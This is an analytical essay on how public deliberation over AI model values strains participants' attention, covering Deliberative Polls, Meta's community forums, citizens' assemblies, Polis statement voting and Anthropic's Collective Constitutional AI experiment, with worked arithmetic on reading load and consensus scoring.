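# Participant overload and disengagement in large-scale deliberation over AI values

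## Why asking thousands of people about AI behaviour strains their attention

A model constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train or guide an AI model. Two of the best known come from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its models, and Anthropic uses the text directly in training. OpenAI first published its version, the Model Spec, in 2024 and reorganised it around five core values in October 2026, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

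Much of what these documents settle is concrete. In an example from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and it counts as a violation if the model first presses the user to justify the business on ethical grounds. Plenty of reasonable people would prefer that the model ask for that justification, and no experiment could prove them wrong.

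Developers ask the public how AI should behave for roughly the following reasons. OpenAI argues that a clever enough model can work out mathematics without detailed rules, but that intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make between values. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the premise that no single person or institution should make those choices for everyone. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, calls the documents that set out such choices the highest-leverage point in alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. The people who write these documents may also lack knowledge that the public has. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, sees a wide gap in beliefs and priorities between AI insiders and everyone else, and thinks decision makers rarely listen to what the public could tell them about living with AI.

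AI companies have started asking the public how AI should behave. In an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic drafted a constitution from public votes on short statements. For a 2025 study, OpenAI gathered the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Anthropic also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries the broader question of what they want from AI, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report*.

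### Polling people and letting them deliberate

A poll adds up the opinions people already hold or make up on the spot. In deliberation, people exchange reasons before they judge. The two methods can give very different results.

In 2011, when the Japanese government was considering whether to privatise the pension system, organisers ran a Deliberative Poll, a format associated with the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin. A random sample answers a questionnaire, spends a long weekend studying balanced information and discussing it in small groups, and then answers again. Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont’s Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, reports that support for privatisation fell from 69% to 29%. He thinks it obvious that support fell because people came to understand that they would carry the investment risk of their own retirement. The size of the shift doesn't prove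 that the second answer was better, but a government following the poll would have made opposite decisions before and after the deliberation.

Participants can finish a poll in minutes, with little effort. But polls cover only a few judgements, allow no discussion and can give different results depending on how a question is worded, as *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out. Deliberation takes more attention because people have to read or listen to each other's reasons.

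### Overload, disengagement and judgement quality

Participants are overloaded when they face more contributions than they can read and weigh in the time they are willing to give. The same page of comments can therefore overload a nurse on a ten-minute break but not a retired lawyer with a free week.

The idea of overload goes back to the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the observation that people can evaluate only so much information. Arana-Catania, van Lier and colleagues (2021), in *Citizen Participation and Machine Learning for a Better Democracy*, write that people who receive more than they can evaluate turn to mental shortcuts and are more likely to make systematic errors. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, list party cues, emotional reactions and group identity among these shortcuts.

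Organisers are overwhelmed too. Arana-Catania and colleagues report that annotators in Chile's constitution-making process coded more than 280,000 submissions by hand in a very short time, while the organisers of Ireland's constitutional convention had too many submissions to analyse and selected some at random. Institutions can at least hire annotators, an option that individual participants don't have.

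Disengagement means declining to join, leaving early, not returning for a later round, or answering with little thought. Organisers can easily count the people who leave early or don't return, but they can count those who never join only if someone kept a list of invitations. People who answer with little thought are the most difficult case because they appear in the data as full participants.

Overload can cause disengagement, but so might "rational ignorance", an idea political scientists have long written about. In Fishkin's account, a person with one voice in millions has little reason to study a complex issue, because their opinion will make no noticeable difference. Such a person may stay away before reading a single comment. Enríquez and colleagues suspect that mental strain most affects people with less education or less time. If so, the views of those who remain will tilt towards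 the privileged.

Judgement quality means how informed, reasoned and stable participants' conclusions are and, where a question has a right answer, how accurate they are. Some of this is measurable. Fishkin's criteria in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2019) include whether participants gained knowledge, whether they could engage with evidence and arguments on both sides, whether the discussion avoided distortions, and whether the final judgements had identifiable reasons behind them. Fishkin also looks at opinion change, which seems less reliable on its own because people can change their minds for bad reasons.

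### The reading arithmetic

"Scale" covers at least three quantities that people tend to treat as one: the number of participants, how much their opinions differ, and how much argument the organisers present to each of them.

The number of participants, the disagreement among them and the amount each person has to read can change independently. A thousand copies of a campaign group's form letter add up to a large headcount and a lot of text with almost no diversity, and Enríquez and colleagues note that open comment periods on government regulations attract masses of duplicate submissions. An organiser who picks a dozen people because they disagree gets a small group with diverse views. In OpenAI's 2025 study, about 1,000 people each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, with four possible replies to each. OpenAI had selected the prompts in advance, so doubling the number of recruits would not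 have given anyone more to read. When a bigger exercise seems to wear people out, it helps to check which of the three grew.

When every participant is expected to read every other participant's contribution, each person's reading grows with the size of the group. If 1,000 people each write 50 words, perhaps three sentences, each of them has 999 × 50 = 49,950 words to read, about the length of a short novel. At 240 words a minute, that takes 208 minutes, or about three and a half hours. All 1,000 participants together would need roughly 3,500 person-hours to read texts that may have taken a few minutes each to write. These figures don't include time to compare, reply or reconsider.

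In general, if *n* people each write *w* words and read at *r* words a minute, the total reading time in minutes is

*n* × (*n* − 1) × *w* ÷ *r*.

For large groups *n* × (*n* − 1) is very nearly *n*², so the total grows with the square of the number of participants. Each newcomer adds to everyone else's pile and also arrives with a full pile of their own. Ten times the people means about ten times the reading for each person and a hundred times the reading overall:

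| Participants | Words by others, for each person | Reading time for each person | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 21 minutes | 34 hours |
| 1,000 | 49,950 | 3.5 hours | about 3,500 hours |
| 10,000 | 499,950 | 35 hours | about 347,000 hours |

If each of the 81,000 people in Anthropic's exercise had written 50 words for all the others to read, each would have had about 280 hours of reading, or seven working weeks. In practice, participants skim and skip, and they get through duplicates faster than new arguments. But people tend to treat repeated information as if each repetition were independent evidence, a habit that Enríquez and colleagues list as "correlation neglect", so someone who reads 400 versions of one argument may become too sure of it.

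The constitution itself adds to the reading. Anthropic wrote it with Claude as the primary audience and says it put precision ahead of accessibility. Yuval Shany replies in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that if the company thinks the text is inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version better suited to those readers. OpenAI avoided this problem by showing people sample conversations instead of the Spec.

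Capping how much each person reads makes the total reading grow in proportion to the number of participants instead of its square. If each person reads only 20 contributions of 50 words, that is 1,000 words, or about four minutes. But each contribution then gets only 20 readers on average, however large the group becomes. That is 2% of a group of 1,000 and 0.2% of a group of 10,000, so although everyone can contribute, almost all participants will miss any given contribution.

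### Fishkin's trilemma

The arithmetic is part of a wider problem that Fishkin calls the trilemma of democratic reform. The trilemma involves three aims: participation (as many people as possible take part), equality (each person's view counts the same) and deliberation (people think the issue through). Fishkin argues that familiar institutions can usually achieve two of these aims, but undermine the third in doing so.

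A random sample that meets to discuss an issue combines equality with deliberation, because everyone had the same chance of selection and participants have time to hear one another, but it excludes nearly the whole population. Open public meetings combine inclusion with deliberation, because anyone may come and talk. However, those who come tend to be unusually interested, so some perspectives carry too much weight and others are missing. A national vote combines inclusion with equality, because millions take part and each ballot counts once, but most voters have little incentive to study what they are voting on.

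Enríquez and colleagues describe the practical outcome as "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many." Fishkin doesn't think the trilemma is unavoidable, though. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay citizens to gather in groups of 500 and talk in smaller circles of about a dozen. Nobody had managed to hold one when Fishkin defended the idea in 2020. The cost is an obvious worry, and is part of the reason Fishkin's team began work on an automated moderator for online groups.

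The plan puts citizens in circles of 12, so each person has only 11 others to hear, whether the country has a million citizens or a hundred million. If each of them wrote 50 words, that would be 550 words, a little over two minutes of reading. Like the cap, the circles limit how much each person has to take in, but they are friendlier and allow real conversation. They have the same weakness as the cap, because each person hears from 11 fellow citizens rather than the whole nation. Someone, or something, still has to carry what each circle said to all the others.

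### Why overload is hard to see in questions of value

Organisers can detect overload as error when a question has a right answer. If people are given too many clues about the distance between two cities, for example, an organiser can check their estimates against a map. But questions about model behaviour often have, in OpenAI's words, "no one morally correct answer". If a participant replies that a chatbot should refuse to write a cruel joke about a politician, an organiser cannot tell from the reply whether the participant thought about it for an hour or scrolled through the question in a few seconds.

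Overloaded people may fall back on party and group identity rather than answer at random. A careful analyst might spot random answers, but answers based on identity may well be quick, confident and fairly stable, so asking again a month later wouldn't reveal the overload. Stability is part of judgement quality, but stable answers alone don't show good judgement.

Organisers can look for indirect signs of engagement. They can test factual knowledge before and after, or see whether participants can give reasons and state the case against their own view. Organisers detected the Japanese shift on pensions because they asked the sample the same question twice; an ordinary poll would have recorded only the initial 69% support. OpenAI asked its participants to explain their rankings, which provided some reasoning to inspect. But it conceded that people had judged each behaviour in isolation, without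 weighing one principle against another. Better methods, it said, would need more context and more time for deliberation, but a large crowd of volunteers is unlikely to give that time.

There are five main views about what to do about participant overload. Advocates of mini-publics, small groups drawn by lot to mirror a population, would ask far fewer people and give them time to learn and argue. Supporters of statement voting would still ask thousands of people, but have each person vote agree, disagree or pass on a sample of other people's short statements. Developers of AI mediators, such as the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground from participants' written opinions, would have a language model do most of the reading. Others would use AI representatives, agents that take part in people's place based on information about their views. Some critics doubt that the amount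 of reading is the main problem, because they think people disengage when their input changes little.

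## The case for small groups drawn by lot

Fishkin's answer to rational ignorance is to put people in a group small enough for one voice to matter. If everyone else votes by tossing a coin, one person's vote has about an 8% chance of breaking a tie among 100 other voters, and about a 0.08% chance among a million. Real voters don't toss coins, so these figures only illustrate the difference in scale. Members of a small group also have a more ordinary reason to prepare, since the others at the table will want to know what they think.

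The Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, argues that deliberation "only works well in small groups" and puts the limit between a few dozen and a few hundred people. Beyond that, some people have to deliberate on behalf of the rest. Advocates of mini-publics want to choose those people by lot. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* calls citizens' assemblies "proven methods for expressing an informed, coherent will on complex issues" and cites an OECD count of almost 600 of them by November 2021. The count is evidence that public authorities are willing to hold assemblies, but not that the assemblies reached good conclusions.

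### How the procedure reduces overload

Meta's Community Forum of October 2023, a Deliberative Poll about how AI chatbots should behave, is a good example of the procedure. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*).

Organisers first limit the number of contributors. In a stratified draw, they sort the population by traits such as age, sex and education, and pick people from each category in proportion to its size. For Meta's forum, the polling firm YouGov recruited from online panels that people join by choice, then weighted the answers to match each country's mix of age, gender and education. A small draw can miss minority views. If 2% of a population holds a view, a random group of 40 has a 45% chance of including nobody who holds it, and a group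 of 150 has a 5% chance. Stratifying by age or education doesn't help much if the view has little to do with either.

Assemblies commonly pay their members, which buys more of their time, especially from people who would otherwise lose wages or need childcare.

Members of a small group can read briefing materials instead of large numbers of other people's comments. Participants in Meta's forum received 38 policy proposals, each with background and arguments for and against, and could watch video versions. They didn't have to read the same argument repeatedly or search for the opposing case. But whoever writes the briefing decides which arguments everyone hears, so Stanford had an advisory committee vet the materials.

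Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, so each person has to listen to only a few others. In Meta's forum, the groups met by video, and Stanford's software managed the queue of speakers, moved the groups through the agenda and intervened when someone was uncivil. It also nudged people who hadn't volunteered to talk, which makes it harder to sit through the event without thinking.

Near the end of each discussion, the group agrees on a few questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, so members don't have to research every technical point themselves. Participants in a Deliberative Poll fill in the closing questionnaire individually, so the group doesn't have to negotiate a joint text, but citizens' assemblies usually write recommendations and vote on them. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where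 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

The procedure can still overload people if the agenda is too long. If a group of ten had ten hours to discuss Meta's 38 proposals, each proposal would get about 16 minutes, or roughly a minute and a half per person. The Snohomish residents each spent at least 25 hours on a single subject, for a total of more than 1,000 hours.

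A knowledge test suggests that Meta's participants didn't absorb everything they received. The briefing materials contained the answers to all five questions, including what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (make things up). The share of correct answers to that question rose from 39.5% to 60.0% in Germany and from 34.0% to 49.6% in the United States. But about half of the Americans and two-thirds of the Brazilians still got it wrong after the event.

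### What the forums on AI found

Besides the 2023 forum, Stanford has run two large Deliberative Polls on AI with Meta. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) covers one on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* covers the other, an Industry-Wide Forum that also involved Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft.

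| Date | Participants | Countries | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | Principles for AI chatbots |
| October 2024 | Nearly 900 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | How proactive and personal AI agents should be |
| November 2025 | 503 | India, United States | How companies should build and deploy AI agents |

Participants in the 2023 forum changed their minds considerably on some questions. At the start, 33.6% of the Americans wanted a chatbot to remind users that it is a bot every time it answers. By the end 19% did, and the share preferring occasional reminders or a single notice at registration grew. Support for letting chatbots draw on a user's past conversations without telling the user fell in all four countries. In Brazil, it fell from 41.6% to 30.2%.

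People's answers can change between two surveys for reasons unrelated to deliberation. To allow for this, the organisers also surveyed a control group of 1,108 people twice without inviting them to the event, and subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change. On the secret use of past conversations, the average rating among Brazilian participants fell by 1.06 points while the control group's rose by about 0.09, so the organisers attribute a fall of about 1.15 points to the forum.

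Of the 144 such comparisons, 36 in each country, 30 were statistically significant: 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about 7 at the threshold used. So the forum changed opinions, but on most proposals participants' opinions didn't shift detectably more than those of people who didn't take part.

Chang and colleagues reply that the unchanged opinions matter too, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That seems fair, but it lets supporters count any result as a success, by treating changed opinions as learning and unchanged ones as confirmation. Other signs of engagement are therefore more useful. "Don't know" answers became rarer on most proposals. In Germany, for instance, they fell from 19.2% to 5.3% on whether chatbots made for amusement should favour edgy answers. An ordinary poll would also have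 recorded the answer of a Brazilian participant who told BIT, "I'd never stopped much before to think about the topic."

In the 2025 forum, participants liked AI agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing. These answers are specific enough for a product team to use.

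It is harder to tell what the sponsors did with the results. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says the 2023 forum was meant to complement input from experts and other stakeholders. Meta's staff told Democracy Technologies, an outlet that covers digital participation, that the commitment was "very real" but that the company was still working out how to bring such input into its system. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the findings and calls the event a possible blueprint for later collaboration, but names no product that changed as a result. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the 2025 results underscored the importance of the company's existing focus areas. She may be right, but results that support a company's existing plans are a poor test of whether a forum could change them. The lab planned another Industry-Wide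 Forum for 2026, with more companies.

Sponsorship is another concern, because a company that sells AI paid for the 2023 forum. After the forum, the share of participants who thought that AI has a positive impact rose by between 4 and 9 percentage points in every country. Better information may explain the increase, but outsiders would have more reason to trust it if someone else had paid.

### Landemore's global assembly

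Landemore wants assemblies that no AI company controls. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, starts from the fact that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower AI development in September 2026. Each company still fears that its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other.

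Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game from Rousseau. Hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing faith in the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. If AI companies are in a stag hunt, they need assurance that the others are slowing down too, rather than a world government to force them.

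Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. Outside evaluators with access to the companies' systems could do the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, which won't reassure a rival, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

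A lottery has an advantage because neither Washington nor Beijing would have picked the members. But the argument depends on the game being a stag hunt, because a company that would rather win the race than share a safe slowdown would keep racing even if assured that others would slow down. Assembly members also couldn't inspect a data centre themselves and would have to rely on the evaluators for the facts, so it may be better to give them questions of principle. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

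Campaigners for assemblies on AI are still doing groundwork. In September 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI, which wants citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance, was holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. A global assembly would also need people from different countries to deliberate together despite speaking different languages. Meta's 2023 forums avoided this problem because participants from each country, including Brazil and Germany, deliberated separately in their own language.

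### Lafont's objection: deferring to strangers

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that mini-publics leave almost everyone out. Landemore quotes her as saying there can be "no democratization without improved mass deliberation". In a deliberative democracy, people are supposed to obey a rule because they have had the chance to examine and contest the reasons for it. The members of a mini-public get that chance, but everyone else has to defer to a group they didn't join, didn't elect and can't vote out.

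Better deliberation doesn't remove the difficulty and may make it worse. The draw is supposed to make the group resemble the population, but the more its members learn and change their minds, the less their conclusions resemble what the population thinks. When Brazilian participants turned against the secret use of past conversations, their views moved away from those of the control group, who hadn't heard the arguments. People outside the forum may reasonably ask why the participants' new opinion should count for more than their own.

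One reply is that people already defer to somebody. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* draws the comparison with Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which a small internal team wrote with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. A Claude user didn't choose that team either, and a random sample at least contains people in the user's position. So a mini-public could improve on the present arrangement even if Lafont is right about what full legitimacy requires.

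Another reply is that a mini-public can advise without deciding, and publish its reasons so that others can judge them. This works only if it publishes the reasons as well as the percentages. The 2024 report on Meta's forum presented mainly numbers and left the participants' arguments for later reports. When a company can ignore a forum, outsiders have less reason to object to it, but participants also have less reason to attend.

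Landemore takes Lafont's worry seriously and would like many more people to deliberate. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, she gives up on including everyone in one discussion and considers two substitutes. Many people could work online on different parts of a common question, with algorithms handling the complexity. Or a country could hold many randomly selected assemblies, with new members each time, so that people encounter the full range of views over the years. AI could help with either, but Landemore doesn't want it merely to add up everyone's raw opinions, since people would then never exchange reasons.

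Under rotation, a country with 50 million adults would need more than 333,000 assemblies of 150 people for everybody to serve once. That would take about 333 years at 1,000 assemblies a year, or about 33 years at 10,000 a year. The faster pace would give most adults a turn in their lifetime, which partly answers Lafont, but nearly everyone would still be deferring to somebody else on any particular question.

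### Who accepts the invitation

Selecting people by a fair lottery doesn't help much if many of them don't take part. According to YouGov's records of the 2023 forum, the firm surveyed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476, about a third, said they were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the rest for the control group. Of those invited, 1,545 (39%) took part. If the organisers had invited everyone who was interested and the same share had taken part, about 13% of the people surveyed would have deliberated.

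Almost all the disengagement took place before the event. Of the 1,545 participants, 1,541 completed the final survey, although the rate would be similar if the organisers had counted as participants only people who stayed to the end. Participants in every country rated the event at 8 out of 10 or higher. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the people who came, and a much larger number did not.

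Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative" and consider the results generalisable to each country's population. That seems too confident. Weighting can correct for age, gender and education, but not for curiosity about AI. Comparison with the control group can't show whether the results generalise, because its members had also said they were interested. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot less than a year after ChatGPT's release, which suggests they were unusually keen.

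In most countries this might not matter much, since chatbot users and non-users generally held similar views. In the United States, however, users were 20 to 30 points more favourable to letting people use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance. Suppose only 30% of American adults had used a chatbot, instead of the sample's 60%. With a gap of 25 points, the sample would overstate support by 7.5 points, and correcting for this would lower the initial figure from 37% to about 30%.

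Defenders can reply that open consultations do worse, because all their participants are self-selected. A government could also make service compulsory, as many do for juries, but an AI company can't, so it has to rely on payment, convenience and persistence.

### Cost and delay

Mini-publics cost a lot per participant. For the 2023 forum, YouGov had to survey more than ten people for each one who deliberated, and the organisers needed briefing materials in four languages, a committee to check them and experts to answer questions. Software did the moderators' work, which makes adding groups cheaper. Supporters can also argue that a sample of several hundred people can stay the same size however large the population is, so consulting a large country need not cost more than consulting a small one.

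Delay may be a bigger problem than money. The participants met in October 2023 and the results came out in April 2024. By the next forum, in October 2024, the organisers had moved on from chatbots to agents. A principle such as telling users they are talking to a machine should outlast several generations of products, but companies also need answers about features they will release next month.

Landemore now accepts that assemblies may be too slow to come first. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes starting with a worldwide consultation in which language models gather people's views and draft a text within months. People would then deliberate with each other online, and local and national assemblies would lead up to a global one that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. Landemore would still prefer to begin in person, but considers a mainly online consultation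 "the only format fast enough".

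## The case for having many people vote on a sample of short statements

Landemore's online consultation would begin with a very large number of people, and someone would have to make sense of what they wrote. Supporters of statement voting think participants can do much of this work themselves, if each votes on a few dozen statements and statistical methods combine the partial answers into an estimate of the whole group's views.

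### Why a few dozen votes each may be enough

A pollster can estimate a country's support for a policy by questioning a random sample of its people. Statement voting does the same for every statement on a list. If 1,000 people each vote on 40 of 300 statements, each statement gets about 133 votes. If the people who see a statement are chosen at random, that is enough to estimate its support to within about 8.5 percentage points. The organisers can therefore learn roughly what the group thinks of every statement without anyone having to read all 300.

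With 10,000 people and the same 300 statements, the margin of error falls below 3 points and nobody has to read more than before. This only works if the number of statements grows more slowly than the number of participants. If every newcomer also wrote a statement, each statement would still get only 40 votes. But Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, found that only 15.8% of participants had written a statement in 119 conversations on Polis, the best-known platform for statement voting.

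Voting also takes little time. The median participant in Gelauff's data cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes. If 1,000 people did the same, they would spend about 66 hours in total, compared with the 3,500 hours they would need if each read 50 words from everyone else.

A longer list doesn't seem to take up more of people's time. In conversations that participants could realistically finish, the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements, compared with 15% in open-ended ones, which typically had more than twice as many statements. But the median first session lasted 226 seconds in both kinds, and people cast a similar number of votes (33 and 27). Gelauff suspects that an achievable list encourages people to finish it, though participants weren't randomly assigned to short or long lists, so the conversations may have differed in other ways.

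Supporters also like that participants help set the agenda. Polis is a "wiki survey", meaning that respondents can add their own items, whereas in OpenAI's 2025 study the company chose the prompts. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) write in *Polis* that a wiki survey should let people contribute as much or as little as they like, let them define what the conversation is about, and adapt to the answers as they come in.

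### How Polis works

Polis dates from 2012 and had its first big test in 2015, when nearly 2,000 people, including taxi drivers and Uber drivers, used it to discuss whether and how Uber should operate in Taiwan. The discussion was part of a public consultation process called vTaiwan.

The organiser writes a prompt and some seed statements, so that the first visitors have something to vote on. The median organiser in Gelauff's data wrote 23 seed statements. Participants then see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements of up to 140 characters, but can't reply to anyone else's.

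The software chooses which statement to show next by a weighted lottery, a step called routing. Each statement's weight is

priority = [*a* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

where *a* is the estimated share of voters who agree with it, *p* is the estimated share who pass, *E* measures how strongly the statement separates participants from one another, and *S* is the number of votes it has received. The last factor gives new statements a chance. It starts at 9, drops to 3 after ten votes and then approaches 1.

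The votes go into a table called the vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty because most people haven't seen most statements. To draw its map of opinion, Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. If two people agreed with a statement and one disagreed, everyone who hasn't voted on it gets +0.33. Polis generally leaves out people with fewer than seven votes, since their rows would consist almost entirely of averages.

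Each participant's row of votes is a point in a space with one dimension per statement, and nobody can picture a space with 275 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which participants differ most, and Polis uses the top two to draw a flat map. In the Uber conversation, the first direction separated Uber's supporters from its opponents and captured 22% of the variation in votes. The second captured 6.2% and seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation. The map showed the main dispute clearly but left out more than 70% of the variation.

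Next, Polis sorts people into opinion groups using a method called k-means. The method places a few centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average position of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries between two and five groups and keeps the number that separates them most clearly.

Polis calculates the group-aware consensus for each statement by estimating the share of each group that agrees and multiplying the shares. In Taiwan, the anti-Uber group rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. Both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed such agreement. That seems right, because the organisers would have had to think of the acceptable wording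 in advance.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that gathers public input on AI, used a modified version of Polis to write a constitution for a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) believe the model was the first to be trained on principles the public supplied collectively.

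The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without the filter had produced poor data. They assumed this wouldn't bias the sample much, which seems optimistic. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT as of March 2023, so the filter may have excluded much of the public.

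Participants started from 21 seed statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." They had to cast at least 30 votes before they could write anything, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. Even so, moderators kept only 275 of the 1,127 statements that participants contributed.

The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of 38 each. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34, but they may have divided by the number of statements (1,127) instead of the number of participants. Polis also found two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people, which total 92 more than the number of participants. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps some people took part from two devices and the software counted them twice.

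Depending on which figure is used, a typical participant voted on 34 to 38 of the 275 remaining statements, or 12% to 14%. At 25 words per statement, 38 statements take about four minutes to read, while all 1,127 would take nearly two hours. Even with this lighter load, the organisers got up to 139 votes on each of the 275.

To decide how many statements to include, the organisers counted the distinct ideas in the constitution Anthropic was already using for Claude and found 95. They then added the public's statements in descending order of group-aware consensus until they also had 95 ideas. The last statement included scored 0.723. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true reference point for the cutoff and say they chose it to make the two constitutions comparable. Staff merged similar statements by hand and reworded each one as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful"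 became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and tended to describe what the model should do instead of what it should avoid.

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two scored about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model, 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Human raters found the models similarly helpful. On harmlessness, they slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's own constitution, by 22 Elo points, which is equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

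When asked whether the Moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why scientists consider it real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model declined political questions more often, and its answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum.

The experiment shows that statement voting can produce a text that changes a model without making it noticeably less capable. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model does what the participants wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed the constitution. The model's lower score on a stereotype test was welcome, but participants hadn't voted for it. They also never said which principle should take priority when two conflict, so the model had to resolve such conflicts itself.

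### The arithmetic of group-aware consensus

The choice of statements depended heavily on the consensus score, which can differ a lot from ordinary popularity. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its overall support is

(0.95 × 708 + 0.50 × 386) ÷ 1,094 = 79%.

A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other could win a referendum easily, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, well below the cutoff of 0.723. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and is included.

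Even if the larger group is unanimous, a statement needs the agreement of 72.3% of the smaller group. If everyone voted on it, about 107 members of that group, or a tenth of all participants, could keep it out by disagreeing or passing. Small and colleagues designed the score this way to guard against the tyranny of the majority.

The protection only helps a minority to block statements, though. If 95% of the smaller group and 50% of the larger one agree with a statement, it also scores 0.475, so the smaller group can't get its own priorities into the constitution without broad support from the larger one. And a minority can only block statements if the clustering puts its members in a group of their own. Fifty people who share a view but are scattered across both groups have almost no influence on the score. Other methods select statements in proportion to the number of people who support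 them, which gives minorities a better chance of getting a statement in.

The number of groups matters as well. If a share *p* of every group agrees with a statement and there are *G* groups, the score is *p* multiplied by itself *G* times, or *p* to the power *G*. The same level of support therefore earns a lower score when the software finds more groups:

| Opinion groups | Score with 86% support in every group | Support needed in every group to score 0.723 |
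|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 92.2% |
| 5 | 0.47 | 93.7% |

So a statement can pass a fixed threshold with two groups and fail it with three, even though nobody has changed their mind. With a different number of groups, Anthropic's constitution would still have had 95 ideas, because the organisers were filling a quota, but the order of the statements might have changed. Organisers could take the *G*-th root of the score to make a threshold mean the same for any number of groups.

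This matters more because the number of groups isn't a solid fact about the participants. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each calculation from the previous result, so the final grouping depends partly on the order of events. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, the number matched Polis's own in only 70 of 112 conversations. The recalculation gave more groups in 33 conversations and fewer in 9, though neither number is necessarily right. Polis also always looks for at least two groups, so it will try to split even a crowd that mostly agrees. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) adds that PCA wasn't designed for yes-or-no data and doubts that the clustering method is a sound choice for supporting deliberation.

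In small conversations, a few dissenters can be enough to exclude a statement. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a vTaiwan consultation on AI regulation in which 104 people voted online and Polis reported five opinion groups, averaging about 21 people each. With Anthropic's cutoff of 0.723, two dissenters in each group would have been enough to exclude a statement.

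### Later uses on AI questions

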